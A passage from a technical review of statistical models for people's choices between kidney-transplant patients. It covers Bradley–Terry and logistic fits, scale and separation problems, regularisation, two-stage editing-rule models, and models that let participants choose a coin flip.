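Three patients can each have a free score of their own. In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues there were 2,880 possible patients, and nobody could estimate 2,880 scores from the 60 answers in a session. The usual solution is to build every score from the patient's features, *s(**x**) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …*, so that the researcher only has to estimate one weight per feature. Subtracting one patient's score from the other's gives

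*ln [P(A) / P(B)] = w₁(x₁ᴬ − x₁ᴮ) + w₂(x₂ᴬ − x₂ᴮ) + …*

This is *logistic regression*, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, applied to the differences between the two patients. Boerstler and colleagues fitted it to each participant separately. They also tried adding the raw feature values, which lets a drink count differently for patient A than for patient B, but this hardly improved the fit.

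The equation has no constant term. A constant would mean that the participant favours one position on the screen even when the patients are identical. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), the manual for the software Freedman and colleagues used, explains how to estimate such a bias. Its example is home advantage in baseball, which multiplies a team's odds of winning by about 1.35.

To find the weights, let **d** be the chosen patient's features minus the other patient's, for each answer. The log-likelihood is

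*ℓ(**w**) = Σ ln [1 / (1 + e^−**w**·**d**)],*

with one term per answer, and the software looks for the weights that make it as large as possible. When there is a maximum, it satisfies

*Σ (1 − P) **d** = 0,*

where *P* is the probability that the model gave to the answer the person actually chose. Each answer pulls the weights towards agreeing with it, and it pulls harder the less the model expected it. An answer to which the model gave a 95% chance pulls with a force of 0.05. One to which it gave a 5% chance pulls with a force of 0.95, which is 19 times as much. This makes careless answers to easy questions expensive. A participant who clicks on the wrong patient in a lopsided pair drags down the weights of all the features that favoured the other one.

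### What the size of a weight means

Suppose a participant's fitted weights are 0.10 per life-year and 0.50 per dependent, so one dependent is worth five life-years. If one patient would gain ten more life-years than the other but has one fewer dependent, that patient's score is higher by 10 × 0.10 − 0.50 = 0.50, and the participant chooses that patient with probability 0.62.

A second participant has weights of 0.20 and 1.00. The score difference doubles to 1.00 and the probability rises to 0.73, but a dependent is still worth five life-years. The two participants may well care equally about dependents and differ only in how consistently they answer, so their weights per dependent, 0.50 and 1.00, are not enough to show that the second cares twice as much.

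The answers fit these possibilities equally well. *Experimental measurement of preferences in health care using best-worst scaling (BWS)* sets out the algebra. If a person's score for a patient is **w** · **x** plus noise of size *k*, dividing everything by *k* gives (**w**/*k*) · **x** plus noise of size 1 and leaves every choice the same. Software sets the noise to a standard size, so the weights it reports are the person's weights divided by the size of that person's noise. Halving the noise therefore has the same effect on the fit as doubling how much the person cares. Because *k* cancels out in the ratio of two weights, we can compare ratios between people, but not single weights.

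The standard size of the noise is a convention. SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, another software manual, notes that the logistic formula fixes the variance of the noise in each score at π²/6, or about 1.6. The same preferences therefore produce weights about 1.3 times as large as they would if the variance were 1.

Health economists often run into this problem because they like to compare groups, such as patients and doctors. An apparent difference in preferences ("taste") can be a difference in noise ("scale"), and *Taste or Scale?* (2026) is a recent warning about this. In *Accounting for Scale Heterogeneity in Healthcare-Related Discrete Choice Experiments*, Wright, Vass and colleagues (2018) found 278 health studies that compared the preferences of different groups. Only 49 discussed the issue and only 20 dealt with it formally. Noise differed between groups in 13 of those 20, so it would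 be risky to assume that it didn't in the rest. Some models estimate each group's noise, but Davis, Burton and Kragt use five examples in *Discrete choice models* to show that analysts can misread those as well.

Boerstler and colleagues dealt with this by rescaling each participant's weights so that their squares add up to 1. The two participants above then get identical weights, 0.20 per life-year and 0.98 per dependent. Rescaling is sensible before comparing what people value, but it discards any information in the original size of the weights about how consistent the participants were.

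Ratios can be very imprecise. *Preferences for aspects of antenatal and newborn screening*, a review of choice experiments, criticises studies that gave a ratio without a margin of error, apparently on the assumption that a ratio of two well-established weights must be well established too. The first participant's true weights are 0.10 per life-year and 0.50 per dependent, so a dependent is worth five life-years. If this person answered 60 random pairs that use the life-years and dependents from the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, a rough calculation gives standard errors of about 0.03 for the weight per life-year and 0.2 for the weight per dependent. The 95% interval for the value of a dependent would then run from about one life-year to about twelve. With 600 answers it would run from a little under four to between six and seven, provided that the person's weights stayed the same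 throughout.

### When a person gives few answers

With few answers, the fit can also fail altogether for the most consistent people. Suppose a participant answers ten questions in which the patients differ only in that one would gain ten more years than the other, and picks the longer gain every time. A weight of 1 per decade gives those ten answers a joint probability of 4%, a weight of 2 gives 28%, a weight of 5 gives 94% and a weight of 10 gives 99.95%. The probability keeps rising with the weight, so there is no best weight.

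Statisticians call such data *completely separated*, meaning that some set of weights gives the chosen patient the higher score in every answer. Multiplying those weights by any number above 1 then raises the likelihood, so no finite weights maximize it. This happens easily, for example when a participant always goes by life-years and considers dependents only to break ties, because a large enough weight on life-years reproduces all of that person's choices.

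Software does not always warn the user when an estimate is infinite. Kosmidis and Firth (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, fitted a Bradley–Terry model to 262 basketball games. The Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games. A standard program gave no warning and put the team's score, relative to the San Antonio Spurs, at −19.24 with a standard error of 845, when both numbers should have been infinite. Anyone who took them at face value would have found no evidence that Philadelphia was worse than San Antonio, which had won 13 of its 17 games.

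Free scores are especially likely to be infinite. Hamilton and colleagues state the condition for finite scores: however we split the patients into two groups, somebody must have chosen a patient in the second group over one in the first. Each participant in the survey by Freedman and colleagues saw each of the 28 pairs once. If a participant's choices followed a consistent ranking of all eight patients, free scores fitted to those choices alone would be infinite. They would be finite only if the choices formed a cycle through all eight patients, with each chosen over the next and the last chosen over the first. Freedman and colleagues avoided this problem by pooling all participants' answers.

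*Regularisation* fixes the problem with individual fits by subtracting a penalty for large weights from the log-likelihood. A common penalty is proportional to the square of each weight, which corresponds to assuming beforehand that the weights are normally distributed around zero. *Particle algorithms for optimization on binary spaces* (2011) uses this penalty to restore a maximum when the data are separated. Kosmidis and Firth study a different penalty, based on the *Jeffreys prior*, which depends on how much information the questions carry at each set of weights. They prove that it always gives finite weights, as long as the features vary independently enough for the weights to be distinguishable. In the ten-question example, it has the same effect as adding half an answer for each patient.

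| Answers and method | Weight per decade | Chance of choosing ten more years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 for the longer gain, no penalty | infinite | 100% |
| 9 of 10 for the longer gain, no penalty | 2.20 | 90% |
| 10 of 10, penalty of 0.05 × weight² | 3.36 | 97% |
| 10 of 10, penalty of 0.5 × weight² | 1.63 | 84% |
| 10 of 10, Jeffreys penalty | 3.04 | 95% |

The weights are unstable in the sense that a single slip lowers this one from infinity to 2.20. A penalty makes the weight finite but also largely determines its size. The same ten answers give 1.63 or 3.36, depending on the penalty strength the researcher chose. With the squared penalty, the result also depends on the units. If the researcher measured life in years and applied 0.5 × weight² to the weight per year, the result would be equivalent to about 5.2 per decade. Researchers therefore usually put all the features on a common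 scale first. The Jeffreys penalty does not depend on the units.

Regularisation can improve predictions when answers are scarce, because it keeps a few unrepresentative answers from producing extreme weights. But it pulls the predicted chances towards 50%. It also tends to shrink a weight most when the answers contain the least information about it, so it can change the trade-offs between features as well as the overall size of the weights. If few of the questions were informative about dependents, the fitted weights may make them worth two life-years when the participant would have said five. A weight near zero can therefore mean that the person doesn't care about a feature, or only that the survey had few questions that tested it.

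### The kidney survey

Freedman and colleagues pooled the 8,092 answers of their 289 participants, so the model's probabilities describe a participant drawn at random from the sample.

The researchers fitted the model twice. In the first fit, they estimated a separate strength for each of the eight patients, which takes seven free numbers because the best patient's strength is set to 1. In the second, they modelled each patient's score as a weighted sum of age, drinking and cancer, plus a random deviation.

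The published results of the second fit seem to contain a printing error. Adding scores is equivalent to multiplying strengths, so the strength of a patient with two disadvantages should be the product of the strengths of the two patients who each have one of them. The table gives 0.132 for the young cancer survivor and 0.291 for the young heavy drinker. Their product is 0.038, but the table gives 0.089 for the young patient with both disadvantages and 0.038 for a 70-year-old with neither.

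The likely explanation is that the rows are sorted by preference and the numbers in this column by the patients' identification numbers. Moving each number to the patient with the matching identification number makes all the products come out right:

| Patient | Comparisons won | Free strength | Feature-based, as printed | Feature-based, re-matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, light drinker, no cancer | 94% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
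| 30, light drinker, cancer | 77% | 0.236 | 0.132 | 0.291 |
| 30, heavy drinker, no cancer | 63% | 0.103 | 0.291 | 0.132 |
| 70, light drinker, no cancer | 56% | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.089 |
| 30, heavy drinker, cancer | 44% | 0.036 | 0.089 | 0.038 |
| 70, light drinker, cancer | 36% | 0.024 | 0.012 | 0.026 |
| 70, heavy drinker, no cancer | 24% | 0.011 | 0.026 | 0.012 |
| 70, heavy drinker, cancer | 6% | 0.0028 | 0.0034 | 0.0034 |

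The products alone don't prove which strength belongs to which disadvantage, since they would also hold if, for example, age and cancer swapped places. But the re-matched column, unlike the printed one, ranks the patients in the same order as the free strengths. The error doesn't affect the paper's simulations of a kidney exchange, which used the free strengths.

Taking logarithms of the re-matched values gives the weights. Being 70 instead of 30 lowers a patient's score by 2.42, heavy drinking by 2.03, and the cancer by 1.23. The 40-year age difference therefore counts about twice as much as the cancer, and heavy drinking about 1.6 times as much as the cancer.

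The strengths predict choices and don't measure importance. The best patient's free strength is about four times that of the same patient with cancer, which means that about 81% of choices between the two should go to the patient without cancer. Freedman and colleagues point out that this doesn't make saving that patient four times as important. The noise in pooled data includes disagreement between participants as well as inconsistency in each participant's own choices. If all 289 participants had thought the cancer a very slight disadvantage and had always chosen accordingly, the patient without cancer would have won every time and the ratio would have been infinite. The researchers wondered whether it would be better to take, for example, the square root of each strength, which would halve all the weights and keep the ranking, but the survey answers offer no way to decide.

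The feature-based model, which has three weights, fits the choices nearly as well as the model with seven free strengths. Their predicted choice probabilities differ by at most four percentage points across all 28 pairs. The largest gap is for a 70-year-old with no other disadvantage against a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had cancer. The feature-based model gives the older patient a 70% chance of being chosen, and the free-strength model gives 66%.

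The small errors still follow a pattern. In the free strengths, cancer divides the strength of an otherwise ideal patient by 4.2, that of a patient with one other disadvantage by 2.9, and that of a patient with both other disadvantages by 4.1. A model that adds weights has to use the same factor each time, and the fitted factor is 3.4. Age and drinking show the same pattern. The best and worst patients are further from the other six than the additive model allows.

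One explanation is that individual participants combine the features in some other way, for instance by giving special treatment only to a patient with no unfavorable features. Another is that every participant adds up weighted features, but the weights differ between participants. Whatever their weights, nearly all participants would agree on the best and worst patients, while their disagreements about the other six would bring those patients' pooled strengths closer together. In that case the pooled weights may not describe any participant. If half the sample cared only about age and half only about drinking, the pooled model would give both features a substantial weight and imply a rate of exchange between them that no participant would accept. The pooled strengths are compatible with either explanation, and only models of individual participants could distinguish the two.

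## Fitting the rules of thumb that people report

The pooled kidney survey did not show whether individual participants added up weighted features or decided in some other way. To investigate this, Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public from January to July 2024. The interviewees imagined joining a hospital committee to write new rules for allocating kidneys. Each made three choices between two patients and explained them aloud.

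In the first pair, the patients differed only in two features that the interviewee had already called relevant, and each feature favoured a different patient. The second and third pairs were the same for everyone and came from the study by Boerstler and colleagues, whose participants had often changed their answers to them. Of the 20 interviewees, 14 chose patient A in the second pair and 12 did in the third.

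### How twenty people explained their choices

Ten interviewees applied thresholds or treated a feature non-linearly in some other way. Three considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many. One of them, comparing a parent of one child with a parent of two, said that "the suffering is enormous in both situations". Four counted waiting time only once it reached five to ten years. The interviewers had told everyone that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average, and these four often reasoned from that figure. Given a different figure, they might have chosen a different cut-off out of the same concern about urgency, so treating the cut-off itself as their principle would be a mistake.

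Interviewees also simplified the comparison between patients. Seven set aside small differences in features they cared about. One of them ignored a two-year gap in waiting time and chose based on years of life gained. When the choice was hard, eight based it on a single feature and four gave each patient points. In the third pair, one patient had a dependent and would gain 10 years of life, while the other had no dependents and would gain 20. One interviewee chose the patient who would gain 20 years. Another thought the pros and cons cancelled out, so chose the patient with the dependent, who had waited longer.

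Four rules come up repeatedly in these explanations:

- A *threshold* reduces a feature to whether it has passed a cut-off, such as having any dependents at all.
- *Counting*, which psychologists call tallying, favours the patient who is ahead on more features, however large or small each lead is.
- Deciding on the *most important feature* means choosing whoever is ahead on that feature and ignoring the rest.
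- A *strict ranking* puts the features in a fixed order. The person compares the patients on the first feature and moves on to the next only if the patients are equal.

An invented pair of patients shows how these rules can disagree. Patient A has three dependents, would gain 12 years and has waited 4 years. Patient B has one dependent, would gain 15 years and has waited 3 years. The last column first applies two thresholds, so it counts only whether a patient has any dependents and whether they have waited at least five years.

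| Comparison rule | Numbers as given | After the thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | A, by 2 to 1 | B, by 1 to 0 |
| Strict ranking: dependents, then years gained, then waiting | A, on dependents | B, on years gained |
| Most important feature: years gained | B | B |

Two people who both count favourable features can choose different patients if only one of them uses thresholds. To predict either person's choices, a researcher needs to know how that person interprets each feature and how they compare the patients.

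Some interviewees had no settled rule. While explaining themselves, four changed their minds about whether a feature mattered. One first said that working hours after the transplant should not count, then began to use them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six said they were unsure of their judgments, and some of these wanted more information about the patients.

The interviews also give some support for weighted scores. At the end, interviewees rated how well five strategies, including going with their gut and choosing the option they would regret least, described what they had done. Most said that giving each feature a priority weight fitted best, with if-then rules in second place. But they could give only the relative importance of the features, not precise weights. Many also confused the strategy they had used with the one they would recommend as a policy.

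### Whether people know their own rules

People can be sincere but wrong when they explain how they made a decision. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurately people report the way they make everyday choices. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, each described by nine attributes. They then reported how much each attribute had mattered and which shortcuts they had used. The researchers compared these reports with models fitted to the choices.

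People were good at reporting their weights. The average correlation between a person's reported and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. They were worse at reporting their decision method. The models included six methods, built from shortcuts such as using a single attribute or weighting all the chosen attributes equally, and between 35% and 47% of participants named the best-fitting one, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. Other people who saw the same choices and tried to infer the decider's weights and method did worse than the deciders, so the deciders probably had some inside knowledge.

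If this carries over to choices about kidneys, we should trust the interviewees more about which features mattered than about how they combined those features. It may not carry over fully. Morris and colleagues point out that people may be unwilling to notice or admit biases in choices that involve other people. Their measure of accuracy also treats the fitted model as the truth. Because that model assumed fixed weights and no interactions between attributes, an interviewee who correctly reported using a conditional rule would look mistaken.

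### Editing the features, then comparing the patients

Cousins and colleagues turned the reported rules into a two-stage model. In the first stage, an *editing rule* for each feature converts the feature's value into a number. The rule might leave the value unchanged, drop the feature, apply a threshold, or make extra years count for less when the patient would already gain many. In the second stage, a comparison rule determines the choice from both patients' edited values.

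Many models have this general form, so the researchers narrowed them down with five axioms about a person's choices. *H(A, B)* denotes the probability that the person chooses patient A over patient B.

1. *Complementarity*: *H(A, B) = 1 − H(B, A)*. Swapping the patients' positions on the screen makes no difference.
2. *Weak transitivity*: *H(A, C) = f(H(A, B), H(B, C))* for some continuous function *f*. How often the person picks A over B, and B over C, determines how often they pick A over C.
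3. *Codomain span*: for any patient A and any probability *p* between 0 and 1, there is a patient B with *H(A, B) = p*.
4. *Noninteractive compositionality*: change one feature of A to get patient B, a different feature to get C, and both to get D. Then *H(A, D)* depends only on *H(A, B)* and *H(A, C)*.
5. *Conditionally interactive compositionality*: this is the same as axiom 4, except that it does not apply when one of the changed features belongs to a chosen set *ω* of condition features.

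Complementarity lets a model use the same editing rules for both patients. Without it, a model that takes the two descriptions as separate inputs has to estimate the value of a dependent twice, once for each side of the screen.

Complementarity alone barely constrains how a person chooses. The researchers prove that any choices that satisfy it can be written as a function of the difference between two scores, as long as the patients can be listed. The proof gives the patients the scores 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. No two pairs then have the same difference, so the function can look up the answer for each pair, even if the person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

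Axioms 2 and 3 rule out this trick. Together with axiom 1 they imply that

*H(A, B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)),*

where *s* is a score for each patient and *σ* is a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. To see roughly why, imagine a chain of patients in which the person picks each one over the next 51% of the time. Axiom 3 guarantees that such chains exist, and axiom 2 that chains with the same number of links always lead to the same probability. The number of links between two patients therefore works as a difference in scores, and *σ* converts it into a probability.

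Good derived the Bradley–Terry model by assuming one particular *f*, in which odds multiply. Leaving *f* open also allows Thurstone's model, where *σ* is the normal curve.

Under Axiom 4, the score is a sum of editing rules, one for each feature, *s(**x**) = h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + …*. Axiom 5 allows each editing rule to depend on the patient's condition features. For example, years gained could count fully for a patient without dependents but hardly at all for a patient with dependents.

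Restricting the editing rules produces familiar models. If every rule multiplies the feature by a weight and *σ* is the logistic curve, the model is the logistic regression of the previous section. A *monotonic* model allows any rule that never changes direction, including thresholds and diminishing returns. The table shows how many free numbers each version needs in the first kidney study, where four features had three values each.

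| Model | Editing rule for a feature | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | The value times a weight | 4 |
| Monotonic | Any steps, all in the same direction | 8 |
| Conditional on one feature | Separate monotonic rules for each value of that feature | 20 |

### Rules that the axioms exclude

Taken literally, the axioms do not fit a perfectly consistent person. If someone always picks A over B and always picks C over B, we cannot infer how they would choose between A and C, so no function *f* could give the answer. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that weak transitivity is incompatible with certainty. Axiom 3 also requires a patient for every possible probability, but the first kidney study had only 81 patients. These idealisations are tolerable. For example, a model can closely approximate a strict ranking by making the score for the first feature much larger than the rest.

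A more serious problem is that the axioms exclude some rules that the interviewees reported, such as counting. This rule gives a patient one point for having more dependents than the other patient, whether the lead is one or two. In a model that adds up edited values, the points for two dependents over zero must equal the points for two over one plus the points for one over zero, so these can't all be one point. The general two-stage description allows counting as a comparison rule, but the version that the researchers fitted does not.

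Ignoring small differences causes the same kind of trouble. Suppose someone favours the patient who has waited longer, unless the gap is two years or less, in which case they go by years gained:

| Patient | Years waited | Years gained |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20 |
| B | 3 | 15 |
| C | 5 | 10 |

This person chooses A over B and B over C because both gaps in waiting time are small. But C has waited four years longer than A, so they choose C over A. No set of scores can reproduce these choices. The model could fit a threshold on each patient's own waiting time, but this person's threshold applies to the difference between two patients' waiting times. Seven of the 20 interviewees reported a similar threshold.

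The researchers describe their axioms as an ideal that people would want to follow, and accept that real decisions sometimes depart from it. This makes sense when the departures are slips or effects of screen position. It is harder to defend when someone thinks a two-year difference in waiting is too small to matter, because the model will treat part of that view as response noise.

### The test on kidney choices

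Cousins and colleagues, who presented the work at a machine-learning conference in 2026, used the answers that Boerstler and colleagues had collected. They analysed 15 participants in the first study, with about 383 usable answers each, and 40 in the second, with about 330 each. They fitted separate models for each person to a random 70% of that person's answers, tested them on the other 30%, and repeated this 20 times. They also simulated five decision-makers, DM1 to DM5, who used rules based on the interviews and made 1,000 choices each.

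The table gives the average accuracy on the held-out answers, with the standard deviation in brackets. The researchers fitted the two-stage model in two ways. *Cross-entropy* fitting maximises the likelihood, while *hinge* fitting only penalises choices that are not clearly on the right side of the boundary.

| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage, cross-entropy | 90% (6) | 90% (5) | 89% (10) |
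| Two-stage, hinge | 90% (6) | 89% (6) | 89% (8) |
| Logistic regression | 90% (6) | 89% (5) | 85% (7) |
| Neural network | 89% (5) | 86% (6) | 87% (8) |
| Random forest | 86% (5) | 85% (4) | 87% (8) |
| Decision tree | 83% (6) | 79% (6) | 82% (11) |
| "Bradley–Terry" | 90% (6) | 78% (6) | 77% (6) |

According to the appendix, the model in the row labelled "Bradley–Terry" computes each patient's score with a two-layer neural network. Logistic regression on feature differences is also a Bradley–Terry model, but it computes the score as a weighted sum. Its 11-point lead in the second study is therefore no evidence against the Bradley–Terry formula.

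The paper does not explain why this network did so badly. Too few answers can't be the whole reason, because with 700 answers for each simulated decision-maker it reached only 77%, while the ordinary neural network in the table reached 87%. A problem with how the researchers trained it seems more likely.

For real participants, the two-stage model matched logistic regression in the first study and beat it by at most one point in the second. One point is about one answer in a test set of about 99, and is much smaller than the spread of five or six points. The spread alone wouldn't rule out a small but consistent advantage, since the researchers fitted both models to the same people. But they also report that the two models had comparable accuracy for every participant. So the test supports the claim that editing rules don't reduce accuracy, and gives little reason to think that they improve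 it.

### Why accuracy can't identify the rule

Suppose Daniel compares patients by decades of life gained (one, two or three) and number of dependents (none, one or two). He always picks the patient who gains more decades. If both gain the same number, he prefers a patient with any dependents to one with none. Otherwise he picks at random.

A linear model with a weight of 1.0 per decade and 0.4 per dependent correctly predicts every choice where Daniel has a preference. Where he has none, any model will be right half the time, so his true rule is no more accurate than the linear model. The two differ only when the patients gain the same number of decades and one has one dependent while the other has two, which happens in about 7% of random pairs. In those pairs the linear model favors the patient with the second child, but Daniel thinks the second child should make no difference.

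The same thing can happen with real participants. A linear approximation gets the size of some differences wrong, but this changes the predicted choice only when the patients are nearly tied. People answer those choices least consistently. Comparing the predicted probabilities with the answers would be more sensitive than counting correct predictions, but a survey with few informative pairs may still be inconclusive.

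### One participant and five simulated ones

The best argument for the two-stage model is that it shows more about how a particular person decides. The researchers give the example of participant P4 in the first study, whose fitted model gives the most weight to dependents and drinking and hardly any to past crimes. Having one dependent rather than none makes a large difference, but a second adds little. Decades gained count only if the patient has no dependents. Logistic regression also showed that dependents and drinking mattered and crimes did not, but it missed the threshold at one dependent and the condition on decades gained.

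The evidence for these specific claims about someone's moral thinking is thin. The two-stage model predicted 78% of P4's held-out answers and logistic regression predicted 76%, a difference of about two answers per test. The features also had only three values, which makes it hard to tell a threshold from diminishing returns, since both give a large first step and a small second one.

The condition is even less certain. The program chose which feature the other rules should depend on by testing on a held-back fifth of the fitting data, or about 54 answers for an average participant. With so few answers, chance typically moves a model's accuracy by five or six percentage points, so the program might have picked a different condition with a different sample. Nobody seems to have asked P4 whether the description was right.

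The researchers knew the rules that the simulated decision-makers followed, so they could check whether the fitted models recovered them. One simulated decision-maker, DM1, gives a point to the patient who gains more years, a point to any patient with dependents, and a point to any patient who has waited more than six years. Random noise shifts the difference in points before DM1 chooses. The fitted editing rules clearly showed both thresholds, including the one at six years. Neither the logistic weights nor the decision tree made them easy to see.

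The two-stage model predicted DM1's choices with 76% accuracy, only slightly better than logistic regression at 74%, while the tree reached 68%. Noise leaves little room for improvement, since a rough calculation suggests that even DM1's exact rule would predict only about 80% of the choices if half of the patients have dependents and half have waited more than six years. Two models that are only two points apart in accuracy can therefore differ greatly in what they reveal about the rule.

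This is better evidence than the real data can provide, but it covers only rules that the model can represent. These include DM1's two thresholds and DM3's rule of adding up points, with diminishing returns for years gained. The model can also closely approximate the strict rankings of DM2 and DM4. The axioms exclude DM5's rule, which is to count the features in favour of each patient. DM5 was also the only simulated decision-maker for whom the two-stage model did not predict better than both logistic regression and the neural network.

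The simulations show that the fitted editing rules can be trusted more if the person decides in roughly the way the model assumes, but they cannot show how often real people use the rules that the model handles well. A researcher who has only the person's answers doesn't know whether the person decides that way, and the fitted rules will look like a tidy set of curves even for someone who counts features.

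### What a reader can learn from each model

In the kidney data, the most accurate models were also among the easiest to interpret, although people often assume that interpretable models have to be less accurate than opaque ones. The comparison is not quite fair, because the tree, the random forest and the neural network received the two patients' features as separate inputs, with no indication that the two sides of the screen were equivalent. But the results give no sign that interpretability reduced accuracy here.

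A logistic regression gives the reader one weight per feature, which is easy to understand and dispute, but it can't show a threshold. A decision tree can show thresholds and conditions, and P4's tree included both the special role of a first dependent and the condition on decades gained. But trees are poor at adding up the effects of several features. A tree needs a long series of branches to balance five features against one another, and even then it isn't very accurate.

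The two-stage model has one curve per feature, or several if the feature's effect depends on a condition. A person can look at the curve for dependents and judge whether a second child should count. A neural network may contain the same threshold for dependents, but nobody can find it by reading the network's weights. Explanations of the network's output produced afterwards usually cover single decisions and may not match the actual calculation.

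Opaque models can be more useful when there is much more data. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* explains that a neural network needs no prior assumptions about how people decide, but generally needs plenty of examples. The Moral Machine supplied them for driverless-car dilemmas. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) used a neural network trained on these data to improve a simple model, in which people add up the value of the pedestrians on each side and save the more valuable group. The researchers looked for cases where the simple model fell short of the network, worked out which features it lacked, and added them, which closed much of the gap between the two models.

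*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* applies the same method to choices between options with several attributes. Its reference model is Centaur, a large model of human behaviour in psychology experiments. The researchers had a language model propose a strategy that might explain participants' choices, then revised the strategy using cases that Centaur predicted correctly and the strategy did not. The final model predicted choices as well as Centaur did and was still interpretable.

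This suggests that it is sensible to use the opaque network to estimate how much there is to explain in people's choices, and the readable model to explain it. This works less well for one person's views about kidneys, because a few hundred answers are too few to make the network a reliable reference. Pooling many people's answers would bring back the problem that the model may not describe any one person.

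How much readability matters depends on what people want from such a model. In *Position*, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked 150 Americans to choose between three kinds of equally accurate AI system. One could not explain its decisions. The other two explained theirs accurately, but one reasoned in an unfamiliar way and the other reasoned like a person. A majority preferred human-like reasoning in five of 16 areas, including medical allocation.

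The survey probably overstates the demand for human-like systems. The human-like system was compared to "a thoughtful, informed person", while the alternative was described as one that could feel "foreign", so some participants may have been choosing thoughtfulness. Because the two systems were assumed to be equally accurate, the answers also don't show how many wrong predictions people would accept in exchange for reasoning they recognised.

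The same paper discusses what to do when a person's explanation conflicts with their choices. In its example, a hiring manager says that educational diversity matters but favours graduates of elite universities. Keswani and colleagues suggest showing the manager the conflict and asking whether to correct the model or the decisions. That seems right if the aim is to find reasons that the person endorses, because a model that fit the choices better would only reproduce the preference for elite universities more accurately.

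They also propose questions that change only the features a person has called important, to check whether the person's choices follow the stated rule. For Daniel, such a question would compare two patients who gain the same number of decades, but one has a single dependent and the other has two. He has no preference between them, but a survey that makes him choose will record a preference anyway.

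## Allowing people not to choose

When Daniel has to choose between a patient with one dependent and a patient with two in a forced-choice survey, the model treats his answer the same way as an answer from someone who cares a great deal about the second dependent. If he picks at random, his answers only add noise. But if he has a habit for getting past such questions, such as picking the patient who is more like him, the habit will appear in the model as a moral view.

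Researchers can avoid this by letting participants decline to pick either patient. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) gave participants a third option of flipping a coin to decide who gets the kidney.

### Two ways of counting a coin flip

The researchers illustrate the problem with a vote between two options, X and Y. When 16 people have to choose, X wins 10 to 6. When the same people may abstain, X gets 4 votes, Y gets 5, and 7 people are undecided. If each undecided person counts as half a vote for each option, Y wins 8.5 to 7.5, but whether Y should win depends on what the undecided people meant by not choosing.

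In the first study, 62 people could choose a coin flip and another 60 had to pick a patient. Both groups answered the same 15 questions. On every question, the same patient got more votes in both groups. The first group chose the coin flip in 275 of its 930 answers, or 30%.

| Way of counting | Votes for the majority patient |
|---|---|
| Forced group | 83% |
| Coin-flip group, leaving out the flips | 89% |
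| Coin-flip group, counting each flip as half a vote for each patient | 77% |

Neither shortcut reproduces the forced result. For a single pair of patients with these shares, the Bradley–Terry formula would put the majority patient ahead by 1.6 points in the forced group, compared with 2.1 if we drop the flips and 1.2 if we split them. The choice of shortcut can therefore considerably change the size of the fitted weights, even when it doesn't change which patient comes out ahead.

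McElfresh and colleagues report that both differences from the forced group are statistically significant (p < 0.01). Their test treats the votes as independent, although each participant cast 15, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-values suggest.

If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the answers that would have been coin flips went to the majority patient when people had to choose. Many undecided people therefore probably lean towards one patient but think the reason is too weak to settle who gets a kidney. In the researchers' example, two patients differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. Participants overwhelmingly choose the lighter drinker when they have to pick, but most would rather flip a coin if they can. A survey that forces a choice would therefore count one weekly drink against a patient even though most participants would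 leave the decision to chance.

A coin flip can also be a considered answer. Someone may think a lottery is the fair way to choose between two people who both need a kidney, or may not want to be responsible for the decision. The survey offered only one button for all of these reasons.

### Five explanations as formulas

McElfresh and colleagues turned five possible reasons for indecision into models. Each model gives a number to each of the three possible answers, and the chance of an answer is

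*P(answer) = e^(its number) / (sum of e^(number) over all three answers).*

In the table, *s(A)* and *s(B)* are the patients' scores, *g* is the size of the difference between them, and *λ* is a threshold that the researchers estimate for each person. Swapping A and B gives the number for choosing B.

| Reason for flipping | Number for choosing A | Number for flipping |
|---|---|---|
| The patients are too similar | s(A) − s(B) | λ |
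| The patients are too different | s(A) − s(B) | 2g − λ |
| Both are undesirable choices | s(A) | λ |
| Both are desirable choices | s(A) − s(B) | the higher score − λ |
| Neither is better on everything | A's smallest lead on any feature | λ |

The fourth row follows the paper's appendix, because the formula in the main text doesn't match the verbal description. In the last row, a lead is the difference between the patients' scores that comes from one feature, and it is negative if A is behind on that feature.

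For example, suppose a person flips a coin when patients are too similar and has a threshold of 0.5. If the patients have equal scores, this person flips 45% of the time and picks each patient 27% of the time. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the person picks A 57% of the time, flips 35% of the time and picks B 8% of the time.

The second explanation looks odd, since a large difference should make the choice easier. The researchers included it for completeness.

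### What undecided people do when they have to choose

The same models can describe forced answers if we add an assumption about what people do when they can't flip. McElfresh and colleagues assume that, with probability *q*, a person who would have flipped reconsiders until one of the patients comes out ahead, and otherwise picks a patient at random. Let *p(A)*, *p(B)* and *p(flip)* be the chances of the three answers when flipping is allowed.

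1. Reconsidering until a patient comes out ahead leads to A with probability *p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))*.
2. Picking at random leads to A with probability 1/2.
3. The chance of a forced answer for A is therefore *p(A) + p(flip) × [q × p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)) + (1 − q) / 2]*.
4. Because the three chances add up to 1, this simplifies to *q × p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)) + (1 − q) × (p(A) + p(flip) / 2)*.

The paper prints the last formula with *q* and *1 − q* swapped. This shouldn't have affected the fits, because the researchers let *q* take any value between 0 and 1.

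The two shortcuts from the first study are the extremes of this formula. Dropping the flips assumes that *q* is 1, and splitting them assumes that *q* is 0. A value of about 0.54 reproduces the 83% in the forced group. But finding that value required also running the survey with a coin-flip option, so a researcher who has only forced answers can't work out how many of them came from undecided people.

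### Which explanation fits best

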